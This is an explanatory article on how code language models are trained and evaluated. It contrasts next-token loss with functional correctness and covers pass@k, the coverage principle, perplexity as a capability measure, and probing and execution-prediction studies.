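# From predicting code text to writing code that works: next-token pre-training, functional correctness and post-training

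## Program text, program behaviour and tests

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of it. Much of the available training text is program code, so a model that has learned to continue text can also write programs. Unlike prose, code can be run by a computer, and what it does may be right or wrong however its text looks. The first and largest stage of training fits a model to the text of code. Developers use the results of running code mostly in later stages.

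### Tokens and the stages of training

A model reads and writes text as tokens, short strings of characters from a fixed list. Developers compile the list by frequency, so a common string gets its own token and a rare word is split into several. Token boundaries often don't match the boundaries between names, operators and brackets in a programming language. *TokDrift* (2025), a study of nine code models, found that small rewrites that change a program's tokens but not its meaning can substantially change a model's output. Early code models also used token lists made for prose. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced OpenAI's Codex model in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They added tokens for runs of spaces to GPT-3's list, which cut the number of tokens needed for code by about 30%.

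In pre-training, a model goes through an enormous body of text and code, and the training algorithm adjusts it to raise the probability it gives to each token that actually comes next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, puts the scale at billions or trillions of examples and weeks or months of computing on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The product is a base model. (Papers about later training steps also use "base model" for whatever model their own step starts from, even one with some post-training behind it.)

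Post-training is all the training that follows pre-training. It includes supervised fine-tuning, which continues next-token training on a chosen set of prompts and answers. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and the algorithm makes the ones that score well more likely. For code, a computer can score an answer by running it against tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

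### One task, three programs

One small task is to return the sum of the integers from 1 to n, where n is a whole number of at least 0. These are three attempts at it in Python.

```python
# Version A
def total(n):
    s = 0
    for i in range(1, n):
        s = s + i
    return s

# Version B
def total(n):
    s = 0
    for i in range(1, n+1):
        s = s + i
    return s

# Version C
def total(n):
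    return n*(n+1)//2
```

In Python, `range(1, n)` starts at 1 and stops just before n, so version A leaves out the last number and is wrong. Version B is right, and differs from A only by the two characters `+1`. Version C is also right, but it uses the closed formula for the sum instead of a loop (the double slash is whole-number division) and shares hardly any text with B after the first line.

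Following the variables through a run with n = 3 shows where A and B part.

| Moment in the run | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | n = 3, s = 0 | n = 3, s = 0 |
| After the first pass | n = 3, i = 1, s = 1 | n = 3, i = 1, s = 1 |
| After the second pass | n = 3, i = 2, s = 3 | n = 3, i = 2, s = 3 |
| After the third pass | no third pass | n = 3, i = 3, s = 6 |
| Returned value | 3 | 6 |

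A program state is the set of values of all the variables at one moment, such as n = 3, i = 2, s = 3. An execution trace is the sequence of states a program passes through on a given input. *CODERL+* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) writes the trace as S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on up to a final state, and defines the meaning of a program on an input as that complete sequence. Traces can be very long. When n is one million, version B makes a million passes, while version C still does one line of arithmetic.

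A program is functionally correct if it produces the required output for every allowed input. Only the outputs matter, so B and C are equally correct even though their traces have almost nothing in common. Correctness also depends on the task. Someone could trace version A accurately, state by state, and get 3 without noticing that 3 is the wrong answer. A model may likewise be able to predict what a program does without knowing what it should do, or the reverse.

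### What a unit test checks

A unit test pairs an input with a check on the output, for instance that `total(3)` equals 6. Versions B and C pass this test, and A fails it. A set of such tests is called a test suite, and a program usually has to pass all of them to count as correct.

Version A's answer is too low by exactly n, so a test suite that checked only `total(0)` would accept all three programs. Any input from 1 upwards exposes the mistake. But no finite suite can rule out every mistake, because someone can always write a program that stores the right answers for the suite's inputs and returns 0 for everything else.

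In his Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer*, Dijkstra (1972) said that testing can show the presence of bugs but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". He proposed developing a program together with a proof of its correctness. The proof for version B is short. At the start of each pass through the loop, s holds the sum of all the numbers below i. The pass adds i, which keeps the statement true for the next pass. Once the loop has dealt with n, s is therefore the sum up to n. Few programmers write such proofs for ordinary software, so most judgements of correctness rest on tests, which check only a sample of the program's behaviour.

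A test that compares a program's output with one expected output cannot grade solutions to problems that accept several correct answers, so *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) left out contest problems of this kind. A program written by a model may also do damage when it runs, so Chen and colleagues built a sandbox, an isolated environment, before they ran any.

### From text overlap to running the code

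Researchers did not always do this. As late as 2020, the most popular score for generated code was BLEU, according to *CodeBLEU* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020). BLEU comes from machine translation and compares a candidate text with a reference text. It calculates the share of the candidate's single tokens that also occur in the reference, does the same for runs of two, three and four tokens, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares. It then lowers the score if the candidate is shorter than the reference.

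In the sum example, the incorrect version A scores about 87 out of 100, while the correct version C scores about 23. These scores use version B as the reference and count Python's own tokens, ignoring line breaks and indentation.

Ren and colleagues gave similar examples. A candidate that returned the variable x where the reference returned y, and so computed something different, scored 95.47. A correct candidate that differed only in the name of a local variable scored far lower (the paper gives both 68.14 and 75.71). Their metric, CodeBLEU, also compares the two programs' syntax trees and their data flow, meaning which variables get their values from which others. This recovers about half of the lost points in the renaming example. It would raise version C's score only a little, because C's tree and variables are unlike B's. Ren and colleagues considered running the code, but objected that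 each language would need a separate set-up, with its own compiler and computing resources. This was a fair objection about convenience, but running the code was still the only one of these methods that could show that B and C solve the same task.

In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) collected 18,356 C++ programs from the contest site Codeforces, had people describe each line in plain words, and asked a system to turn the descriptions back into code. A program counted as correct only if it compiled and passed both the public tests, which the system could use, and a set of hidden tests. Allowing the system up to 100 attempts raised its success rate from about 25% to 44.7%.

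The Codex paper made this way of scoring standard. Chen and colleagues plotted the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect Codex programs for the same problems and found that the two distributions overlapped heavily, so a higher BLEU score may not mean more working programs. They also argued that human developers judge code by tests. The paper introduced HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python problems, each with a function header, a description and an average of 7.7 unit tests. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub, the source of Codex's training data, already held solutions to many published problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with a single attempt at each, and GPT-3 solved none. Scores have since passed 95%, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), so the benchmark now does little to distinguish strong models.

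LiveCodeBench, by Jain and colleagues, is a growing collection of dated problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, with about 17 tests per problem. The dates make it possible to score a model only on problems newer than its training data. A DeepSeek model did considerably worse on LeetCode problems published from September 2023, the month of its release, than on older ones. GPT-4o's scores fell similarly on problems published from November 2023, its training cutoff. Most likely, both models' training data included the older problems.

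### Counting successes over several samples

A model's probabilities leave room for many continuations of the same prompt, so a user can draw several different programs for one problem. The usual measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. One could estimate it by drawing k programs and looking, but the result would vary a great deal from one draw to the next. Chen and colleagues drew a larger number n of samples for each problem (200 in their experiments), counted the number c that passed, and computed

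pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

for each problem, then took the average over problems. In this formula n counts samples, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples in which every program fails. Subtracting it from 1 leaves the share of groups with at least one success.

Suppose that 3 of 10 samples pass. For k = 1, the fraction of groups with no passing sample is 7/10, so pass@1 is 0.30. For k = 5, C(7, 5) = 21 of the C(10, 5) = 252 possible groups have no passing sample, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. For k ≥ 8, the estimate is exactly 1 because only seven samples failed.

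Chen and colleagues showed that taking 0.3 as the success rate and computing 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵, which gives 0.83, is a biased method. Its estimates are too low on average because the result rises more slowly as the success rate increases. Underestimating the success rate therefore lowers the result more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it.

The value of k changes what a score means in practice. Pass@1 fits a user who takes the first answer, while pass@100 fits one who has the tests and can use them to find a working program among a hundred. A version of Codex further fine-tuned on correct functions scored 37.7% on HumanEval with one sample and 77.5% with a hundred. Chen and colleagues also chose among the hundred without tests, by taking the program whose tokens had the highest average log-probability under the model. This solved 44.5% of the problems, a gain of only about a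 sixth of the difference between the two scores, so choosing by probability often missed a working program that the model had written.

Pass@k scores also depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the samples are, so scores measured at different temperatures are hard to compare. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

### The semantic gap

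Jiang and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what pre-training optimises, which is how well a model fits program text, and what people finally judge, which is whether the program executes correctly. During pre-training, the model receives no direct supervision from tests or execution results. *CodeAlchemy* (2026), which describes a way of producing synthetic training data for code, makes the milder claim that next-token prediction gives a "sparse signal for semantics". On this view, a model learns from a line such as `x = foo(y)` how such lines look, but not what values `x` takes, which branches run or how the state changes.

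Both statements are hard to dispute as descriptions of the training objective, since nothing in next-token prediction runs a program. They are weaker as predictions about models, because a sparse signal could still add up to a good deal over a vast amount of code, and supervision can be indirect. Both papers also propose a remedy for the gap, which gives them some reason to describe it as wide. Only experiments can settle how much a model works out about behaviour from text alone.

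The leading models of late 2026 write working software on a large scale. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes how Codex (now the name of a coding agent), directed by three engineers, filled an empty repository with about a million lines of code in five months. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did much of the work of translating Bun, a widely used set of JavaScript tools, into Rust. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun.

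The port took 11 days and added over a million lines. Willison (2026), commenting on Sumner's account, says a crucial factor was that Bun's existing test suite was in TypeScript, a different language from both the old code and the new. The same tests could therefore check that the new text had the old behaviour. Versions B and C are related in the same way, on a smaller scale. Sumner also spent most of those days reading outputs for bugs and having Claude adjust the process.

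The correctness of a finished product of this kind comes partly from the model and partly from the tests and the people around it. It is an open question which part of training produces the model's contribution, and how reliably it does so.

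## What next-token prediction on code rewards and what it leaves out

In pre-training, the loss measures how poorly a model predicted a text. For a text with tokens t₁, t₂ and so on, it is

loss = −log p(t₁) − log p(t₂ | t₁) − log p(t₃ | t₁, t₂) − …

where p is the probability that the model gave to a token and the bar means "given". A term is 0 if the model was certain of the right token, and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Training adjusts the model to make the total over the whole corpus as small as possible. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, so a token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 nats. Researchers usually report the average per token, which goes by the names "cross-entropy loss" and "log-perplexity", as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains. Perplexity is e raised to that average.

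The probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so e^(−loss) is the probability that the model would write this exact text when sampling from its own probabilities. The loss depends only on the text and those probabilities, not on what the program does when it runs.

### One decisive token among many

Suppose a file in the corpus contains version B of the sum program. The model has to predict the variable name `s`, where `result` would have worked just as well. Later, after `range(1, n`, it has to predict `+`, where a closing bracket would give the faulty version A. In both places, raising the probability of the token in the file from 0.5 to 0.95 lowers the loss by log(0.95/0.5), or 0.64 nats, even though only the second choice affects whether the program works.

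In a 40-token program where `+` is the only token in doubt, this improvement raises the model's chance of writing a correct program from 50% to 95%. It cuts the average loss by only 0.64/40, or about 0.016 nats per token, so someone watching only the average loss could easily miss it.

Small errors also add up over long programs. If each token in a 200-token program has a 99.5% chance of leaving a correct completion possible, the whole program is correct with probability 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per token, the probability is about 82%. Yet the part of the next-token loss that comes from giving probability to tokens that rule out a correct completion falls by only about 0.004 nats per token.

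This simplifies by treating errors as independent and every error as fatal. Real errors probably cluster, since a model that has misunderstood a task will get many tokens wrong together. For the same error rate per token, clustering leaves more programs with no errors. A model can also recover from an odd choice. For example, after writing `range(1, n)`, it can still get the right answer by returning `s + n`.

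### Other correct programs, and wrong ones

Version C is as correct as version B, but if the file contains B, any probability the model gave to C increases its loss. Giving probability to C reduces the loss only on files that contain C. Training on a whole corpus therefore pushes the model towards predicting each version, including the wrong ones, as often as people wrote it.

A hypothetical corpus has 100 answers to the sum task, of which 60 are version B, 30 are the faulty version A and 10 are version C. Two models could divide their probability as follows.

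| Model | A (wrong) | B | C | Average loss per program | Chance of a correct program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the corpus's proportions | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.90 nats | 70% |
| Mostly avoids the bug | 1% | 85% | 14% | 1.68 nats | 99% |

The lowest possible loss on this corpus is 0.90 nats. The model that mostly avoids the bug writes better code but has a higher loss, because it gives almost no probability to a text that appears in 30 of the 100 files. If it gave version A zero probability, its loss would be infinite. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a simpler example. A model that never outputs the letter "Z" could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite.

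In a real corpus, version B is more likely to appear in a file with careful comments and tests, and version A in a beginner's forum question. A good predictor uses these clues, so it can produce worse code for a user whose own code has mistakes. The 2021 Codex paper reported that when the prompt contained code with subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of. The gap grew with the size of the model, and an instruction to write correct code did not remove it. This is consistent with next-token prediction, because buggy code tends to appear alongside more buggy code. But Codex was trained almost entirely on next-token prediction, and developers now use post-training partly to correct this behavior, so the finding is better evidence about the objective than about a coding agent of 2026.

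### Evidence of behaviour inside the text

Jiang and colleagues claim that pre-training gives no direct supervision from execution. This needs some qualification, since people often run programs and write down what happened. A test file may contain `assert total(3) == 6`. Documentation shows example calls with their outputs, and forum posts show code next to the error message it caused. In a project's history, a commit (a recorded change) might replace `range(1, n)` with `range(1, n+1)` under the message "fix off-by-one error", which clearly identifies the earlier code as wrong.

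To reliably predict values like the 6 in such a test, across many functions and inputs, a model has to work out something about what functions return. Next-token prediction can therefore teach a model about program behaviour wherever the text records it, but it does so inefficiently. The loss gives the 6 the same weight as the bracket before it, and the model is also trained to predict outputs that were wrong when somebody pasted them into the documentation. A model can often guess the value without reasoning about the program, for instance by copying it from elsewhere in the file. Experiments that probe a model's internal representations can help distinguish such guesses from predictions based on what the function does.

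The choice of training texts therefore matters a great deal. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in computing efficiency over the period, and better recipes for a 3.7-fold gain. They tested on fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, so the ratio may differ for code.

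### The coverage principle

More pre-training often gives a stronger model after post-training, even though the examples so far make loss look like a poor guide to correct programs. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why. The theory concerns best-of-N sampling, in which a model produces N answers and a checker picks the best. For code with a test suite, the success rate of this method is pass@N. It depends on whether the model gives good answers enough probability to appear among N samples, even if they are far less likely than its most probable answer.

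Write π(y | x) for the probability of answer y to prompt x in the data, and π̂(y | x) for its probability under the model. The coverage profile is

Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = probability that π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N

for a random prompt and an answer drawn from π. Despite its name it measures a failure of coverage, so lower is better. In the sum example, suppose that a model gives version A 33%, version B 66% and version C only 1%. Version C is 10 times rarer under the model than in the corpus, and the other two are slightly more common. Cov₅ is then 0.10, because a tenth of the corpus's answers are at least 5 times too rare under the model. Cov₂₀ is 0.

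The threshold is N because an answer with probability p turns up at least once in N samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. For large N, that is about 95% if p is 3/N, but only about 10% if p is 0.1/N. Chen, Huang and colleagues compare best-of-N sampling with any reference strategy for a task and prove that, with a number of samples proportional to N, its shortfall in success is of the same order as Cov_N between that strategy and the model. In this sense, good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to work well. They describe the link to reinforcement learning as less well understood.

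#### From loss to coverage

One route from loss to coverage goes through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π̂) over answers drawn from the data. On a fixed body of data it equals the model's loss minus the loss of a perfect predictor, so lowering one lowers the other by the same amount. For N above e,

Cov_N ≤ KL / (log N − 1).

The reasoning is that a quantity with a small average cannot often be large. (The −1 allows for answers to which the model gives more probability than the data does.)

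However, the KL divergence adds up over the whole answer. Suppose a model is 0.01 nats per token worse than a perfect predictor. On answers of 100 tokens, the divergence is 1 nat, and N must be about 60,000 to bring the bound on Cov_N down to 10%. On answers of 200 tokens, N must be about 1.3 billion. If Cov_N were as high as this bound allows, sampling would be hopeless for all but short programs.

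The main theorem in the paper gives a better guarantee for maximum likelihood, which means choosing the model with the lowest loss on the training data. If a model gives a fraction ε of the n training answers at most 1/N of their true probability, those answers add at least ε × n × log N nats to its loss compared with the true distribution. The model could offset this only by fitting the other answers better than the true distribution does, which means fitting accidents of the sample. How far it can do that depends on how rich the class of possible models is. With enough data, the gains from fitting accidents are too small to offset the added loss, so a model with poor coverage cannot have the lowest loss.

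The resulting bound on Cov_N shrinks as the number of training answers grows, and does not explicitly depend on their length. One part also shrinks as N grows. The other part accounts for answers too rare to learn from the sample. These answers can greatly increase the KL divergence while hardly affecting coverage. For example, an answer that makes up 1 in 1,000 of the data has about a 61% chance of being absent from a sample of 500. If the fitted model then gives it a probability of 0, the divergence is infinite, but missing this answer leaves only 0.1% of the data uncovered.

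For a simple class of models, in which training adjusts only the weights on fixed features of the text, Chen, Huang and colleagues derive a bound that depends on how much choice an answer involves rather than on its length. Most tokens are nearly certain given the preceding ones, and only a few "pivotal" tokens are uncertain. The 40-token program above is an extreme case, with one pivotal token.

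#### Assumptions and the graph experiment

The main theorem assumes that one of the possible models matches the data distribution exactly, and that training finds the best fit to independent examples. Real training instead takes many small steps. For the same simple class of models, the paper proves that coverage can get worse as answers get longer under ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the basic step-by-step method. Rescaling the steps to limit their size removes this dependence on length.

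Applying the theory to a task also requires data that contains good answers to that task. If only 10% of the data's answers are correct, a small failure to cover the data can become ten times larger on the task, even with ten times as many samples. The theory gives no guarantee for a task whose solutions hardly ever appear in the corpus. The checker must also recognise a correct answer, and weak tests may fail to do so.

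Chen, Huang and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task of reasoning about graphs (networks of points and links). There they could compute coverage, which can't be done exactly for an ordinary corpus because its true probabilities are unknown. The KL divergence fell steadily during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. When N was small, the two predicted pass@N about equally well. For large N, coverage predicted it better, and choosing the checkpoint (a saved stage of training) with the lowest divergence gave a worse pass@N than a selection method designed for coverage. The final divergence rose in proportion to problem length, while coverage stayed about the same.

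The experiment tested one synthetic task rather than code, but it shows that the model with the lowest loss need not be the best one to sample from. The theory and the experiment are consistent if next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage but further drops in loss don't always improve it.

### Loss as a measure of ability

Loss has predicted coding ability fairly well among models that one developer trained in similar ways. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI forecast its results on HumanEval from models that had used at most a thousandth of its computing power, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate for each group. The forecasts were mostly close, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. OpenAI also forecast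 GPT-4's loss from smaller models. Because both forecasts were based on computing power, they show that loss and coding success both followed smooth trends as computing power increased, but they don't show that loss alone determines success.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argues that the various methods for building AI systems mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data, and proposes perplexity as a measure for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards. OpenAI measured its models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and groundbreaking results in mathematics began at about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI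 publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the right tokens rose from about 37% to 47%.

Raschka finds it fascinating that this number still correlates so well with perceived real-world performance, since it measures prediction and not success at tasks. The 40-token program may partly explain the correlation. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The first shows the loss falling by about 0.022 nats per token a year until February 2026. At that rate, the 0.016 nats between a 50% and a 95% chance of a correct program would have taken about nine months. The program is not comparable to the text behind OpenAI's figures. Still, a change that looks tiny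 on a chart of losses can matter a lot, or very little if the gain comes from better guesses at variable names.

#### Problems with the number itself

Loss per token depends on token length. If a model's total loss on a program is 8 nats, the average is 0.20 over 40 tokens but 0.25 over 32 longer ones, although the program is equally probable either way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for the new token list that came with GPT-4o. Mowshowitz also notes that the held-out set is small, and doubts the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact.

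Comparisons between developers are harder still, because a model does better on texts that resemble its training data. Patel and Han therefore compared their models on benchmarks rather than by loss on one fixed dataset. According to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki acknowledges that laboratories are difficult to compare and that nobody knows how low the loss can go. The floor was 0.90 nats per program in the imaginary corpus of 100 answers, but there is no such calculation for real code. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset. They worry more that developers could game a limit on perplexity, though they would still welcome such a limit.

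#### When loss and ability come apart

In the fit by Cotra and colleagues, the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.156 nats a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast as before. Other fits give ratios from about 4 to 10, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Yet two indexes of finished models' capabilities, from METR and the research group Epoch AI, show no matching break in trend.

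As a possible explanation, three METR researchers hypothesized that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason at length before answering. Using these tokens better can raise benchmark scores while barely changing the loss. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI notes that such reasoning does not reduce perplexity. If OpenAI's earlier models improved mostly in their use of output tokens and its recent ones mostly in prediction, the indexes could rise steadily despite a sharp break in the loss.

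gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gives a more ordinary reason for the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, and then applied the accumulated research all at once. The comment rests on public remarks and guesses about which models share a base, so it is far from proof. Anthropic's figures give it some support. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat. Whatever the cause, the break probably reflects OpenAI's own history to some extent, and is weak evidence about how loss and ability are related in general.

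Models with similar pre-training losses can differ widely in capability, which is the clearest evidence against using loss alone to judge capability. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, also differed little in loss. This suggests that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from post-training and the move to models that reason before they answer.

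Anthropic's chief science officer raised the same objection after publishing the company's losses. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. According to Techkoll's summary of Kaplan's argument, large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic greatly improved capability with almost no change in loss. A limit on loss could therefore encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

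In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much the ability of open-weight reasoning models changes when loss is constant. Among models with equally good base models, scores on Epoch AI's index rose 52% as fast as for the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether Ivanov computed perplexity on code, web text or other training data. If the same held for the leading closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, holding loss constant would at most halve the pace of progress.

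## What models learn about execution, from text and from traces

A model could lower its loss a lot just by learning what code usually looks like. *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon* (Maharaj, Saxena and Tamilselvam, 2026), a survey of alternatives to next-token models, argues that next-token models treat code purely as text and have no inherent understanding of execution. High scores on coding benchmarks don't refute this, because a model may have seen similar programs before. A better test is to train a model on a language so small that the experimenters know everything in the corpus, and then check whether the model represents program states internally.

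### A robot on a grid

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, did this with Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around an 8-by-8 grid. They kept five operations: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. They generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 operations and ran each one on five random grids. Each training text contained the five pairs of starting and final grids, followed by the program, but no grids from the middle of a run. They then trained a 350-million-parameter Transformer (the usual architecture for language models) from scratch to predict the next token of these texts.

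To test the model, Jin and Rinard gave it five new input-output pairs and had it write a program, choosing at each step the most probable token that belonged to the language. A program was correct if it turned all five starting grids into the right final grids. By the end of training, 92.4% of the programs were correct.

This ability appeared late in training. During the first half, the model wrote repetitive programs, at one point producing nine pick-up operations in a row whatever the task, and about 10% of its programs were correct. In the next quarter, its programs became varied and its perplexity on the reference programs fell sharply, but correctness rose only to 25%. In the last quarter, perplexity kept falling at about the same rate while correctness jumped to over 90%.

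#### Looking for the robot inside the model

As a model writes, each token changes the numbers inside it, which researchers call its hidden state. Jin and Rinard trained probes, which are small classifiers that each predict one fact from the hidden state. The facts were the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle, all at the current point in the half-written program. The simplest probe, a linear one, reached an average accuracy of 63.2%, and two small neural networks reached 79.1% and 82.3%. In the second half of training, probe accuracy rose closely in step with the share of correct programs (R² between 0.82 and 0.90).

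However, a probe also learns, so it might have learned to execute the operations itself from a hidden state that contains only a list of them. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the operations mean, reran the same programs under the new meanings, and trained new probes to predict the new states from the old hidden states. If the old hidden states contained only a list, the new probes should do as well as the original ones.

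| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right turns exchanged | All five meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| Smaller network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Larger network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The new probes did worse in every case, so the hidden states fit the real meanings of the operations better than the invented ones. Jin and Rinard conclude that the model had learned some of the language's semantics from next-token prediction.

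The conclusion seems sound, but the margin is much smaller than the 82.3% figure suggests. For the larger network, swapping left and right lowered the score by only 1.7 points. A small gap is expected there, since a probe could find the new path by mirroring the real one. The gaps in the last column are larger, but that comparison is less even. Under those meanings, four of the five operations turn the robot instead of two, so its direction may be harder to predict in any case. The prompt also includes the final grids, which match only the original meanings and may have helped the original probes.

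To look for signs that the model plans ahead, Jin and Rinard also trained probes to predict the robot's state after operations the model had not yet written. The evidence for planning is weaker. Guessing that the state will not change is right 83.9% of the time for one operation ahead and 75.6% for two. The larger network scored 79.2% and 77.3%, so it did worse than the guess for one operation and beat it by only 1.7 percentage points for two.

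#### From Karel to ordinary code

This Karel language has no loops, branches or variables, so it can't express even version B of the sum program. Every program in the corpus was a correct answer to its task, whereas real code includes many mistakes. The model never saw a run in progress, but each program came with five records of the results of running it. Ordinary code has tests and example outputs too, but far fewer of them. The experiment therefore shows that a model trained by next-token prediction can infer the intermediate steps of execution from the results, but it doesn't show how far a model would get with source code alone.

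Ahmed, Yu and colleagues (2023) addressed that question more directly in *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned*. They studied BERT-type models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens instead of continuing a text. The models had been trained on real code with no information about its outputs. The researchers hid the comparison operator in an `if` statement, then rewrote the program so that its meaning stayed the same but the missing operator changed. For instance, if a function returns true when `a == b` and false otherwise, swapping the two branches means the operator has to become `!=`.

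The models usually filled in both versions correctly. Giving the local variables meaningless names lowered their scores by at most about 4 percentage points. A model that only remembered the usual form of the function would have put `==` in both places. But choosing among a few operators with both branches in view is much easier than tracing a program's execution.

### Predicting what a program returns

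In the most direct test, a model gets a function and an input and must predict what the function returns. CRUXEval, the standard benchmark for this, has 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, chosen so that an undergraduate-level programmer could work them out in their head. It also has an input-prediction task, in which the model gets the output and must find an input that produces it. According to *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the execution task in LiveCodeBench works like output prediction but uses more complex functions that people wrote for contests. Another benchmark, REval, also tests predictions about the middle of a run, such as which line runs next or what value a variable holds.

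In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) compared several open models from 2025 on CRUXEval's output prediction task, with their reasoning modes switched off. Qwen3-32B scored 72.5%, Llama-4-Scout 61.9% and Gemma-3-27B 60.0%. The team's own Code World Model (CWM), which had trained on execution traces, scored 83.4%, and 94.3% when it could reason at length first, which leaves little room for improvement on this benchmark.

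Even a high score doesn't show how a model gets its answers. Given version A of the sum program and the input 3, a model that follows the loop will answer 3, while one that takes it for the familiar loop that adds the numbers up to n may answer 6. The two methods rarely give such clearly different answers on real benchmark functions, because most familiar-looking code does what it appears to do.

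One approach is to change how a program looks without changing its result. *TREAT* (2025), a framework for testing the reliability of code models, does this with a benchmark called CodeCrash. Some of the changes rename variables and add useless code. Others insert comments that contradict the code, or false hints about the output. For example, the comment "the sum from 1 to n" would be misleading on version A. Misleading comments like this are also fairly common in code that people write.

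#### Changing the rules of the language

Another approach is to change the language so that a remembered answer is wrong. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025), Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues gave 11 models a program in a small C-like language and formal rules for the language, then asked for the final values of all variables. One condition used the usual rules. Another swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that, for example, `+` meant subtraction, `-` meant addition and `<` meant "greater than". The last replaced the operators and keywords with letters from the rarely used Caucasian Albanian script, whose meanings the models could learn only from the rules.

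If `+` meant subtraction in Python, version B would return −1 for n = 3. Its range would stop before 3 − 1 = 2, so the loop would run only for i = 1 and compute 0 − 1.

These results are for 162 short programs that people adapted from coding problems. The rules were in a notation that describes each small step of a calculation separately.

| Model | No rules given | Usual rules | Exchanged symbols | Unfamiliar symbols |
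|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 32B | 84% | 95% | 3% | 77% |
| QwQ 32B | 93% | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| o3-mini | 94% | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 99% | 98% | 100% |

QwQ did well with symbols it had hardly ever seen, but almost always failed when familiar symbols had new roles. It could evidently apply written rules, but apparently kept treating `+` as addition. The failures didn't come from misreading the notation, since most models matched rules to plain-language descriptions almost perfectly in a separate multiple-choice test. The notation still mattered somehow, because QwQ scored 71% with exchanged symbols when the same rules were written in a different formal style with coarser steps.

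Thimmaiah and colleagues conclude that current models often rely on learned associations instead of the rules they are given. Their results support this for most of the models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost unaffected on the short programs. Exchanging the symbols also tests more than simulation, because the model has to override a very strong learned association, and experienced programmers would probably make mistakes too. A low score here is therefore weak evidence of whether a model can run ordinary code, which the second column of the table measures better.

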